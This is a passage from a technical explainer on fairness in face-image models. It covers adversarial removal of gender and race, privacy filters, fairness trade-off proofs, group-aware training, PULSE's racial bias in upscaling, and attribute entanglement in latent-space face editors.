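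‖Dec(Enc(x), y) − x‖² − λ log P(1 − y | Enc(x))

The first term is the difference between the original photograph and the redrawn one. In the second term, P is the probability that the adversary assigns to the wrong label.

Suppose the app user wants to see the 35-year-old woman at 70, and her photograph is labelled 1 for "young". The encoder reduces the photograph, 256 pixels square, to a list of 2,048 numbers. If training has worked, nobody can tell from this list whether she is young, so the decoder must get that information from the dial to redraw her as she is. In training, the decoder also redrew many older people with the dial at 0, so it learned to draw older faces at that setting. When the user moves her dial from 1 to 0, the decoder therefore draws the same woman with an older face. Training used only the labels 0 and 1, but the user can also choose a value in between.

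Without the adversary, the list would still contain the woman's age, and the decoder would learn to ignore the dial. If λ is too small, turning the dial changes little, but if it is too large, the encoder also throws away other information and the pictures become blurry. Lample and colleagues started with λ at zero and raised it gradually to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, which they found essential.

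They then asked people to judge small versions of the results. When the editor added or removed a smile, raters identified the new expression correctly 97.1% of the time but took only 31.4% of the pictures for real photographs, compared with 87.0% of genuine ones. When it opened or closed the mouth, raters identified the new expression only 66.2% of the time but took 79.0% of the pictures for real. The researchers did not test whether the person remained recognisable.

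Face editors and attribute-blind models both separate an attribute from the rest of the face, and differ mainly in what their makers do with it afterwards. A face editor lets the user choose the attribute's value, while a hiring model would receive only the 2,048 numbers that describe the rest of the face. Teru and Chakraborty did something close to this when they trained a gender classifier on a Fader Network's representation after the network had removed race. The variance in accuracy across the five racial categories fell from 11.26 to 6.66, but accuracy also fell in all five. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) lists fair classification and changing the style of pictures as uses for the same method.

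Both kinds of tool also fail if the encoder leaves some information about gender in its list. The editor's gender dial will then do less than it should, and a hiring model trained on the same list can still discriminate. Someone using the editor would probably notice the weak dial, but a job applicant would have no similar sign that the model was discriminating.

### Choosing a direction

Representations of this kind are hard to inspect because an applicant or a judge can't interpret a list of 2,048 numbers. Quadrianto and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the photograph itself. An obvious way to do this would be to turn every woman's photograph into a man's with an editor such as CycleGAN or StarGAN, so that all applicants appeared to have the same gender.

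They reject this as "fundamentally flawed" and ask, "who gets to decide that we should translate in this direction?" Turning women's faces into men's would make a man's face the standard for an applicant, one that only women would have to change to meet. Turning men's faces into women's would be equally arbitrary. With race, somebody would have to choose one group's appearance for everyone, much as happened by accident with FaceApp's "hot" filter. Quadrianto and colleagues instead proposed moving both men's and women's faces to a middle ground.

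No collection of middle-ground photographs exists for an editor to learn from. As they point out, a photograph is not fair or unfair in itself, but only when somebody uses it for a particular task. They therefore defined the result they wanted by splitting each photograph into two parts:

*features of the photograph = part independent of gender + part dependent on gender*

The first part is the new photograph. The second, called the *residual*, is what the network removed to produce it. The features come from VGG19, an existing image-recognition network, so the split applies to shapes and textures as well as the colours of single pixels.

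Training the network that edits the photographs has three goals. A classifier should still be able to predict the correct decision from the new photograph, the new photograph should stay close to the original, and the split between the new photograph and the residual should separate gender from everything else. For the last goal, the method uses a statistical measure of dependence instead of an adversary. The measure compares pairs of photographs and is high if pictures of people of the same gender tend to be more alike than pictures of people of different genders. Training lowers it for the new photographs and raises it for the residuals, which discourages the network from removing details unrelated to gender.

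This measure also works for attributes with many values, such as race, or continuous values, such as age in years. An editor that translates women's faces into men's has no obvious equivalent for age, because a 43-year-old has no single counterpart.

Quadrianto and colleagues applied the method to CelebA, using the label "attractive" in place of an interview invitation. They wanted equality of opportunity, so they compared the shares of "attractive" women and "attractive" men that a classifier identified correctly. The table shows these shares and the gap between them for 20,000 test photographs. The stronger version gave more weight to separating out gender and estimated the dependence slightly differently.

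| Photographs | Accuracy, % | Women found, % | Men found, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.6 | 90.8 | 57.0 | 33.8 |
| Altered | 79.4 | 85.2 | 61.4 | 23.8 |
| Altered, stronger version | 80.2 | 84.3 | 65.6 | 18.7 |

The method closed almost a third of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. But more than half of the improvement came from worse results for women. Among every 1,000 women labelled attractive, the classifier missed 56 more than before, and among every 1,000 men labelled attractive, it found 44 more. The stronger version is better balanced, with 65 more women missed and 86 more men found.

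The network altered men's eyes and lips, and also coloured the lips of some women who weren't wearing obvious lipstick. The version that altered CelebA's labels instead of the pictures mostly gave men the makeup and lipstick labels, and hardly changed the women's labels. It found 74.8% of the "attractive" men, up from 50.9%, but its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.9%. Quadrianto and colleagues then had StarGAN redraw the photographs to match the altered labels, which gave a gap of 23.0 points, about the same as altering the pictures directly.

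The men moved towards the women, because women are more often labelled attractive in CelebA. The results are therefore not much of a middle ground. This direction followed from the labels and the fairness criterion, though nobody chose it explicitly, and different labels could have reversed it. Still, the method makes the direction visible, so people can at least object to it.

Quadrianto and colleagues also found that, on the census records, the network reduced the use of "wife" as a relationship status, which reveals a person's gender. The gap for one standard classifier fell from 9.2 points to 5.6, and accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.2%. An adversarial method had a similar gap, 5.9 points, but an accuracy of only 81.8%. In a preliminary test on another collection of faces, where the task was to estimate age group, the network mostly altered noses. The gap between men and women fell from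 27.2 points to 9.9, while accuracy rose from 52.9% to 60.3%.

### "Attractive" as a stand-in for an interview

Quadrianto and colleagues describe attractiveness as a stand-in for getting an interview "in the world of fame". Their experiment can show that the method narrows a gap in a classifier's errors, but it is much weaker evidence about hiring.

Equality of opportunity assumes that the label identifies people who deserve the positive decision. CelebA's label records only whether a paid annotator found a celebrity attractive, a judgement on which Wu and colleagues' relabellers often disagreed. A classifier that reproduces such opinions equally well for men and women does not necessarily treat them as they deserve.

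The criterion also does not correct any bias in the labels. In CelebA, about 70% of the women are labelled "attractive", compared with about 30% of the men. Suppose a classifier used to select people for interviews achieves perfect equality of opportunity by finding 80% of the people labelled attractive in each group. Out of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would invite 560 women and 240 men who were labelled attractive. That result is fair only if more than twice as many women as men deserved an interview.

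The network may also change the lipstick because it was trained on attractiveness labels as a stand-in for hiring decisions. Makeup can affect whether an annotator calls somebody attractive, but it has no obvious connection with whether that person would be a good accountant. A network trained on real hiring decisions might change glasses, hair or the background instead, or keep no information from the face if none of it is useful.

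A better test would use applicants whose merit is known. FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 invented job applications, gives each applicant an unbiased score and another with gender bias built in. It also contains numerical representations of faces, but *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), which used FairCVdb to study gender bias, did not use them.

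### Filters that hide gender from software

An office that uses face recognition to unlock its doors needs to know who is there, but not their gender. Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, built a filter for this situation. The filtered photograph should look like the original to a human viewer and still match other photographs of the same person in face-recognition software, but gender classifiers should misjudge the person's gender. One concern behind the filter is that somebody with access to a database of faces could profile the people in it by gender without their consent.

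The filter's overall loss again adds up competing goals:

*loss = change in appearance + success of the gender classifier + loss of the match*

The filter also uses two average faces, one of men and one of women, made from the CelebA photographs. It produces two versions of each person's face, one guided by the average for their own gender and one by the average for the other. Training rewards the filter when a gender classifier is right about the first version and wrong about the second. Mirjalili and colleagues found that without this pairing, the filter learned only the weaknesses of the particular classifier used in training.

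They tested the filter on commercial software that was not used in training. The table shows results on three other collections of photographs for the version guided by the opposite gender. The match rate is the share of true matches the software finds when it is set to accept 1% of false ones.

| Collection | Gender errors, original | Gender errors, filtered | Match rate, original | Match rate, filtered |
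|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% | 25.4% | 99.88% | 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% | 18.8% | 90.29% | 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% | 26.9% | 94.97% | 90.81% |

The filter made the software wrong about gender three to seven times as often, while most faces could still be matched. An older method that mixed faces together caused more gender errors, between 40% and 54%, but made people much harder to recognise. The commercial software still gave the right gender for at least 73% of the filtered faces in every collection. The filter may spoil a crude attempt at profiling, but it would not stop an employer's software from using gender.

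A very high error rate can also reveal gender. IntraFace, a research program, misjudged the gender in 72.5% of the filtered LFW photographs, so anyone who knew about the filter could reverse the program's answers and be right 72.5% of the time. Edwards and Storkey's adversary keeps learning during training, so it would learn to reverse its answers, and the encoder would have to hide gender properly. Mirjalili and colleagues' gender classifier stayed fixed, so the filter could succeed by causing wrong answers instead of uncertain ones.

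*PrivacyNet* (2020) extended the approach from gender to several attributes. These filters don't reduce a recruiter's bias, because they are meant to keep the person in the picture looking the same to human viewers.

### Job applicants' photographs in 2025 and 2026

Hiding applicants' faces from recruiters remains mostly a proposal. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025) found that job seekers worry about bias based on appearance and disability in photographs, recorded videos and live interviews. Most existing methods for reducing bias work on text and tables, so they don't address these worries. The paper suggests that applicants could appear as virtual avatars in videos and interviews, but describes its proposals for visual data as largely conceptual. An avatar would hide an applicant's face, but their voice and choice of words might still suggest gender, age or background.

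Developers can also train general-purpose AI models to decline to judge people from photographs. *FairLens* (2026) shows models a picture of a job candidate and asks multiple-choice questions that include "Cannot tell" as an answer. It also asks open questions, and even models that reliably choose "Cannot tell" use reasoning based on appearance when they answer these. A model that declines to judge a candidate may therefore still do so when an employer phrases the question differently.

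The employer can avoid much of this by not asking for a photograph, which removes everything the face would reveal and requires no computing. However, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) cites evidence that the wording of an application can still reveal demographic information after names and other identifiers are removed. To help auditors measure what a photograph adds, Yu and colleagues produced their invented résumés both with and without a synthetic portrait. If the portrait changes an applicant's score, the employer has to explain what it showed about their ability to do the job.

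## Does ignoring group membership make results fairer?

Software that recognises or restores faces needs photographs, unlike an employer assessing applicants. Its developers have to choose between hiding people's gender, age and race from a model and using this information to correct the model's mistakes. Hiding it can make results fairer only if the information is fully removed and its loss doesn't cause new errors that mainly affect one group.

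### What a fresh classifier can recover

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether attribute-blind training has really removed an attribute once the adversary can do no better than chance. Using tweets rather than faces, they trained networks to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the network's representation. They balanced the tweets so that guessing would be right half the time.

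The adversary's accuracy ended up close to 50% in every case. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new classifier on its representations, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets. If the new classifier beats chance, the attribute has *leaked*. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the representations of a network trained without an adversary.

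| Network's task | Hidden attribute | Right without removal, % | Right after removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions another user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions another user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions another user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Removal roughly halved the leakage of race but did little to reduce the leakage of gender or age. On tweets that neither network had processed before, the classifier for race in the first row did even better, at 59.7%. One likely reason for the gap is that the adversary trains on a representation that keeps changing, while the new classifier trains on a fixed one.

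Stronger adversaries helped somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. For age, the best setting left the new classifier with 53.2% accuracy but lowered accuracy on the main task from 74.7% to 69.0%. No setting worked best for all the attributes, and none removed any of them completely. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should never trust the adversary's own score.

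Öztürk and colleagues found the same gap between the training adversary and a later classifier in face recognition. In Alvi and colleagues' age estimator, removing gender information cut a classifier's accuracy on gender from 99% to 56%. This drop is much larger than any in the table, but the final accuracy is about the same.

Incomplete removal can still reduce unfairness, and 56% is a big improvement on 99%. Edwards and Storkey's bound gives an idea of how big. If the groups are of equal size and the best possible classifier identifies people's group correctly 56% of the time, no decision based on the representation can favour one group by more than 12 percentage points. At 99%, the limit is 98 points. For race in the first row of the table, removal lowers the limit from 29 points to 12, or to 19 if the figure for new tweets is the better guide. These limits hold only if nobody can build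 a better classifier, an assumption that Elazar and Goldberg's experiment undermined. A limit that a developer calculates from the adversary's score may therefore be far too low.

### The cost of hiding a real difference

Suppose somebody did manage to remove every trace of the group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this has a price whenever the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of people for whom "yes" is the correct answer:

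*error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ difference between the base rates*

Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants in group A are qualified, and 40 of every 100 in group B. A model that cannot detect the group has to invite the same share of both. If it invites 60 from each, it turns away at least 20 qualified people in group A and invites at least 20 unqualified people in group B. If it invites 80 from each, it could be right about everyone in group A, but at least 40 of its invitations in group B are mistakes. Whatever the share, the two error rates add up to at least 40%, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more.

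If a model invites more people from a group than are qualified, each extra invitation is an error, and if it invites fewer, each missing invitation is an error. A group's error rate is therefore at least the difference between the share of its members invited and the share qualified. Because the model invites the same share of both groups, that share can't be close to the qualified share in each when those are 80% and 40%.

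A good overall score can hide a high error rate in one group. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants and the model invites 80% of all applicants, its error rate could be 40% in group B but 4% overall.

If the model hides the group imperfectly, the minimum falls by the difference that remains between the two invitation rates. A difference of 10 points would lower it from 40% to 30%. Zhao and Gordon tested this trade-off on census records in which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000 a year. Without an adversary, the network's rate of predicting high earnings was 18.9 points higher for men than for women, and it was wrong about 15.7% of people. A fairly strong adversary cut the difference to 3.2 points and raised the error rate only to 16.6%. Making the adversary ten times stronger cut the difference only slightly further, to 2.8 points, but raised the error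 rate to 20.1%.

The bound also assumes the labels are correct. If the 80% and 40% come from managers who underrated group B, some of the decisions counted as errors are actually correct. A model can also sometimes be more accurate because it discriminates. Suppose a photograph contains no information about anyone's qualifications apart from their group. A blind model can do no better than invite everyone, which gives error rates of 20% and 60%. A model that uses the group can invite all of group A and nobody from group B, for error rates of 20% and 40%. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but it rejects all 40 qualified people in group B because of their group. Supporters of blindness object to this kind of decision, and the bound is not a reason for them to accept it.

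Another option is to aim for equality of opportunity instead of equal invitation rates. A perfect model could then invite the 80 qualified people in group A and the 40 in group B. Quadrianto and colleagues used this goal on census records and narrowed the gap between men and women, which reduced accuracy by less than one point.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proposes equal error rates as the goal, which a perfect model would also meet. Zhao and Gordon proved that hiding the group can help achieve this if the correct answers aren't too noisy and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. In their own experiment, it hardly helped. The difference between the error rates for men and women started at 11.5 points and never fell below 10.6.

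### Fairness through awareness

The best decision rule may well differ between groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented ones go into finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that wants the most talented people but knows nothing about the minority's culture might select those who studied economics. By ignoring group membership, it could end up with the minority's less talented students, even if it took the same proportion from both groups.

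Dwork and colleagues want a decision-maker to treat similar people similarly, and to use group membership where it helps to judge who is similar. They write the rule as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here *x* and *y* are two people, and *d* measures how different they are for the task, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (completely different). *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome, and *D* is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of an interview, the rule requires the other's chance to be between 50% and 70%. Within that limit, the employer can pursue its own interests. A measure that accounts for group membership could rate a top engineer from the minority as similar to a top financier from the majority.

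Dwork and colleagues call finding the measure *d* one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They expect machine learning to help with comparisons within a group, but think that comparisons between groups may need human judgement.

The rule doesn't guarantee equal results for groups either. If most of a minority have low credit scores and *d* depends on credit scores, a lender can follow the rule and still offer most of them worse terms. Dwork and colleagues propose requiring equal outcomes for the two groups, keeping the rule within each group, and relaxing it between them. They call this "fair affirmative action".

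Somebody who distrusts decision-makers may prefer blindness to group membership, because an employer that cannot detect the group has less information to abuse. Awareness lets an employer use race or gender and relies on a good measure of similarity to prevent abuse. It is most useful when the same evidence means different things in different groups. That is plausible for a degree in economics, but a recruiter learns so little about talent from a face that there is little to reinterpret. The case for awareness is stronger when the task concerns the face itself, such as recognising a smile. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) makes the general point that a model without group membership may lose valuable information.

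### Blind and group-aware training compared

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches directly in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*. They used small pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cats and trucks, with colour as a harmless stand-in for gender. For five kinds of object, 95% of the training pictures were in colour and the rest in grey. For the other five, the proportions were reversed. A network trained on these pictures identified 89.0% of objects in new colour pictures, while one trained only on grey pictures identified 93.0%. The first network had learned to use colour as a clue to the object, much as a network might learn to associate programmers with men.

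Wang and colleagues then tried several corrections. Adversarial training was meant to remove the difference between colour and grey from the network's representation. Oversampling showed the network the rare combinations more often, such as grey pictures of an object usually shown in colour. A third method, domain-independent training, gave the two groups separate final classifiers on top of a shared network. For a new picture, it adds up the scores from both classifiers, so it needs no group label. All three methods need group labels for the training pictures.

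They repeated the comparison on CelebA, with gender as the group and attributes such as smiling as the target. Here, the score measures how well a network ranks faces with an attribute above faces without it, weighted so that men and women with the attribute count equally. *Bias amplification* is positive if the network exaggerates an attribute's association with gender. For example, if women make up 80% of the people with an attribute but 82% of the people the network labels as having it, the bias amplification is 0.02.

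| Training | Objects, accuracy, % | Faces, score, % | Faces, bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.5 | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 77.6 | −0.061 |
| Separate classifiers | 92.0 | 76.3 | −0.035 |

Adversarial training did worse than no correction on all three measures, and on faces it increased the bias it was meant to remove. Both group-aware methods, separate classifiers and oversampling, did better than no correction. Separate classifiers did best on objects and oversampling did best on faces, though in their summary Wang and colleagues call separate classifiers the best method overall. In another test, where the two groups were pictures from two different collections, oversampling did slightly worse than no correction (78.6% against 79.4%) because the network memorised the few rare examples. Separate classifiers scored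 83.5% in that test and adversarial training 74.1%.

Separate classifiers improved results for 24 of the 34 face attributes tested. They always helped when more than 80% of the people with an attribute were of one gender, as with baldness. For attributes shared more evenly, they could do more harm than good because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from.

To find out why training a network to ignore colour worked so badly, Wang and colleagues trained one on colour pictures alone, so that colour could not be a clue to anything. A simple classifier could still use the network's representation to tell colour pictures from grey ones 82% of the time. Apparently a network picks up this information as it learns to recognise objects, and removing it damages features the network needs. In the main experiment, adversarial training also made the network confuse different kinds of object.

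The experiment tested only partial blindness to group membership. After adversarial training, a new classifier could still tell colour from grey 78.2% of the time, down from 99.0%. For faces, Wang and colleagues accepted an adversarial network as long as a gender classifier's accuracy had dropped by at least one percentage point. A better method of removal might do less damage, although the 82% result suggests that removing more information could do more. Recognising a smile also has a right answer, which a gender label can help a network learn. The experiment doesn't address the objection that an employer should not use gender even if it improves accuracy.

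Both approaches still need enough data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) found that when there are few training pictures, bias gets worse and methods for reducing it become much less effective.

Developers of vision models still use both ideas. *FairEnc* (2026) uses an adversary, among other techniques, to remove demographic information from a model that detects glaucoma, an eye disease. *FairReL* (2026), which detects faked videos of faces, needs group labels for its evaluation but not when in use. The evaluation averages the detector's scores over demographic groups so that results for a large group do not hide poor results for a small one. It also tests the detector on three video collections it was not trained on, since a model that is fair on one collection may not be on another.

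The problem persists in newer networks. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) adapted a large pre-trained vision model to predict age from face photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Its measure of how equally the model treated men and women was 0.539 with ordinary training, and 0.529 and 0.534 with two methods meant to improve fairness. These differences were smaller than the margins of error.

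Some researchers now test whether text models treat groups differently only when group membership should matter. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses sets of 2,000 questions, half of which call for equal treatment and half for different treatment. A model that either always ignored group membership or always used it would fail half of such a test.

A developer who trains a model to ignore group membership still needs group labels to check whether its results are fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains that common measures of group fairness, including equality of opportunity, depend on these labels, which are often hard to obtain because of privacy law or because people don't want to disclose them. Researchers sometimes estimate the missing labels from other data, which means predicting the attribute that the model is supposed to ignore.

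### PULSE and the picture of Barack Obama

A program can treat groups differently without receiving a group label. In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) built a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. When somebody gave it a blurred picture of Barack Obama, it produced a sharp picture of a White man.

PULSE can start from a picture as small as 16 by 16 pixels and produce one of 1,024 by 1,024. Each pixel of the input then has to account for 4,096 pixels of the output, so a huge number of different faces would fit. Older programs were trained to be as close as possible to the true face on average, which led them to blend the candidates into a smooth blur. PULSE looks for a single sharp face that would look like the input if somebody shrank it. It works like this:

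1. It picks a random list of numbers and has StyleGAN, a face generator of the kind used for latent editing, draw the face for that list.
2. It shrinks the face to the size of the input and measures the difference between the two small pictures.
3. It adjusts the list slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds.

PULSE searches only lists of numbers similar to those the generator used in training, because other lists often give unrealistic faces. The search is therefore more likely to find the kinds of faces the generator produces most often. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were White and 10.1% were Black. Most searches start from a White face, and nothing in the program moves the search away from it if a few changes make its shrunken copy match the input. A light-skinned face in shadow can shrink to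 much the same pixels as a darker-skinned face in bright light.

Menon and colleagues looked for other causes. Changing the range of lists that PULSE searched made no apparent difference, and neither did starting from many more random points. The search found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of White faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, but they thought this variation was too small to be the main cause. They concluded that the bias probably came from StyleGAN.

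Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, agreed that the training pictures were biased but showed that the reconstruction method made the bias worse. They trained a generator on 80% dogs and 20% cats, then gave PULSE blurred pictures of both in the same proportions. At 8 by 8 pixels, PULSE turned 101 of 125 cats into dogs, but only 10 of 500 dogs into cats. When they trained the generator on 80% cats instead, PULSE turned 123 of 125 dogs into cats and only one of 500 cats into a dog.

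A program that always chooses the likeliest answer can leave out a less common group entirely. Suppose dogs are four times as common as cats, and a program must draw the animal shown in a blurred picture. If a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce a particular blurred picture, the odds are still 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or two to one, in favour of a dog. If no blurred picture is ever more cat-like than that, the program will never draw a cat.

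Jalal and colleagues choose at random among the plausible faces, with each face as likely to be picked as it is to be the true one. Their program starts from random noise and takes many small steps towards more probable pictures, adding a little new noise at every step so that it doesn't always end at the most likely one. It needs no group labels because it chooses among individual faces. If the true face has a 20% chance of belonging to some group, the result has the same chance, however anyone defines the groups. A user who doesn't like the result can run the program again and get another face.

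In a hypothetical set of 1,000 people, 800 belong to group A and 200 to group B, and their blurred pictures give no clue to their group. For each picture, 80% of the plausible faces belong to group A and 20% to group B. The table shows how many people would get a face from the wrong group under each of three rules.

| Rule | Wrong in group A | Wrong in group B | Wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|
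| Always choose the likelier group | 0 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 200 |
| Draw in proportion to probability | 160 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 320 |
| Draw with the groups weighted equally | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 500 |

Always choosing the likelier group makes the fewest mistakes, but all of them affect group B. Choosing groups at random in proportion to their share of the population gives 800 faces from group A and 200 from group B, matching the population, and makes as many mistakes in one direction as in the other. But it still assigns 80% of group B to the wrong group, compared with 20% of group A, which Jalal and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Weighting the groups equally gives both an error rate of 50%, but it makes the most mistakes of the three methods and requires somebody to label the groups first.

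The experiment with cats and dogs largely matched the theory's predictions. When the generator was trained on 80% dogs and the pictures were 8 by 8 pixels, drawing in proportion got 70 of the 125 cats and 59 of the 500 dogs wrong. It made more mistakes than PULSE overall (129 compared with 111), but it turned 56% of the cats into dogs, compared with 81% for PULSE.

The results for people are less conclusive. Jalal and colleagues' reconstructions of Obama and four other people preserved their features better than PULSE's did, but the two methods used different generators, which could explain part of the improvement. They also counted errors on a larger set of faces, but they compared children with adults and people with and without glasses, not racial groups. Drawing faces in proportion to their probability also cannot correct the probabilities the generator has learned. If the training pictures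 contain too few Black faces, so will the results, and the few that appear may be of poor quality. The problem persists in recent editing tools, which tend to lighten skin.

Jalal and colleagues present the lack of labels as an advantage because people disagree about which groups to count. They prove that no program can give every possible set of groups equal error rates unless it reconstructs every face perfectly. Suppose a program gets the group right equally often for White, South Asian and East Asian people, but sometimes turns a South Asian face into an East Asian one. If all Asian people are counted as one group, that is no longer a mistake, so the success rate for Asian people rises above the rate for White people, and the program becomes unfair even though its pictures haven't changed. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore has to decide which groups to equalise, and needs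 labels for them.

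## Can an editor change one attribute and leave the others alone?

Developers of face editors also depend on labels, because without them it is hard to tell whether an edit to one attribute has altered another. Such side effects are common. Making a woman look 70 may also make her look more like a man, and showing her as a doctor may lighten her skin. Researchers have found ways to reduce these side effects, but none that reliably prevents them.

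### Why blond hair can change a face's gender

Entanglement usually starts in the training photographs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of 1,000 photographs has these labels:

| | Blond | Not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 190 | 410 | 600 |
| Men | 10 | 390 | 400 |

Women make up 95% of the people labelled blond. Suppose an editor like StarGAN has to make a man blond and has so far given him light brown hair. Suppose also that this shade is 20 times as common among people labelled blond as among the rest, for both women and men.

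A well-trained classifier combines the shade of the hair with the pattern in the table. For a man, the hair raises the odds of the label "blond" from 10:390 to 200:390, a probability of 34%. For a woman with the same hair, the odds rise from 190:410 to 3,800:410, a probability of 90%. StarGAN's classification loss, −log p, is then 1.08 for the man and 0.10 for the woman. The editor can lower the man's loss by lightening his hair further, but also by making his face more feminine. The cycle-consistency loss doesn't prevent this if the editor can restore the masculine features when it converts the image back.

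If the collection instead had 120 blond women and 80 blond men, a fifth of each group, the probability would be 83% for both, and feminine features would no longer help. Developers can create this balance by adding photographs or generated faces of blond men, as Li and Abd-Almageed did for classifiers. But CelebA's 40 labels form 780 pairs to balance, and developers cannot balance attributes it doesn't label, such as race.

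### Subtracting the unwanted direction

Entanglement is easiest to measure in editors that represent a face as a list of numbers and edit it by moving that list in an "age" or "gender" direction. Multiplying the matching numbers of two directions and adding the results gives their overlap, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* found an overlap of 0.49 between "older" and "male" in a generator trained on CelebA. Glasses overlapped with "older" by 0.38 and with "male" by 0.52, while smiling had almost no overlap with any of the three. The paper attributes these overlaps to the training photographs, in which older people were more often men with glasses.

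The remedy is to remove the part of the age direction that also changes gender:

*new direction = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂*

Here *n₁* is the age direction, *n₂* is the gender direction, and the dot stands for their overlap.

In a simplified example, a face is described by two numbers, (−0.5, −1.0), the age direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the "male" direction is (1, 0). The face's gender score is −0.5, on the female side of the boundary. Moving the face 2 units in the age direction, to (0.7, 0.6), makes it look older but also raises its gender score to 0.7, on the male side. The two directions overlap by 0.6, so the corrected age direction is (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Moving the original face in this direction to (−0.5, 1.5) makes it look just as old and leaves its gender score at −0.5.

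With the correction, the face had to move 2.5 units instead of 2 to reach the same age. With the real overlap of 0.49, it would have to move about 15% further than it would without the correction. Both papers on the method found that faces moved too far from the boundary no longer look like the same person, so a large ageing edit with the correction may keep the woman's gender but lose more of her likeness.

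The subtraction also removes everything that "older" and "male" have in common, including changes the user may want. Park and He found that grey hair and double chins tend to occur with the "male" label in CelebA, so an ageing edit with the male direction removed might add too little grey hair to a woman of 70.

The method keeps several attributes fixed by subtracting all their directions. In one demonstration, adding glasses to a face also made it older and changed its gender, until the researchers removed the age and gender directions. The person's hair then blended into the background, which the researchers attributed to the link between hair and gender.

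*InterFaceGAN* also reports a test of the uncorrected edits on 2,000 generated faces, each scored for five attributes before and after an edit. In the generator trained on CelebA, the ageing edit raised the age score by 0.50 and the "male" score by 0.35. The side effects also depended on which attribute was edited. Ageing a face hardly affected its score for glasses, but adding glasses raised its age score considerably. Measuring the overlap between two directions cannot reveal this difference, because the overlap is the same whichever attribute the user edits.

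StyleGAN, a later generator, exposed a more serious weakness. It first converts each list of numbers into a second list, where the edit directions were almost at right angles to each other. The ageing edit now raised the "male" score by only 0.03, but raised the glasses score by 0.20. Although the age direction already included glasses, it was nearly at right angles to the direction for glasses alone, so there was almost no overlap to subtract. Someone who checked only the directions would have concluded that age and glasses were independent, even though the edited pictures showed older people in glasses.

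A direction also depends on the labels used to find it. The researchers found theirs with a classifier trained on CelebA's labels, so "older" means what CelebA's annotators judged to be older. They had no label for race, so they had no race direction to subtract. Like PULSE, the generator trained on CelebA also favoured its most common faces. It tended to redraw Asian people as Western before any editing began, so subtracting a direction from the edit could not correct the change.

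### FairFaceGAN's two-part representation

Hwang and colleagues tried to prevent these side effects when training FairFaceGAN. Its encoder divides the representation of a face into two parts, one for the attribute the user wants to change and one for everything else. The decoder uses both parts to draw the edited face.

Two classifiers enforce the division. Each tries to predict the requested attribute, such as blond hair, from one of the two parts:

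*loss = −log p₁ + log p₂*

*p₁* is the probability that one classifier assigns to the correct answer using the part meant for the edit, and *p₂* is the probability that a second classifier assigns to it using the rest. Training adjusts the encoder and the first classifier to lower the loss, and the second classifier to raise it. If both probabilities are 90%, the loss is 0. If *p₁* stays at 90% and the encoder removes enough information about blondness from the rest to lower *p₂* to 50%, the loss falls to −0.59.

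This contest resembles attribute-blind training, but it hides the attribute the user wants to change instead of the person's gender or race. It also doesn't fully separate the attributes, because feminine features help predict blondness and can end up in the part meant for the edit.

FairFaceGAN therefore also uses its separate classifier for gender, race and age to convert the original and edited faces into lists of numbers. If an edit makes a man's face more feminine as well as turning his hair blond, the two lists differ more and a second loss rises.

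Adapting this classifier from UTKFace to CelebA with Ganin and colleagues' adversarial method lowered its accuracy on UTKFace by 3 points for gender, 6 for race and 8 for age band. On CelebA, Hwang and colleagues could check its accuracy only for gender, which it classified correctly 92% of the time. Its accuracy for race on the photographs that FairFaceGAN edited is therefore unknown.

To score the finished editor, they compared the classifier's lists for a whole group of original faces with its lists for the edited copies:

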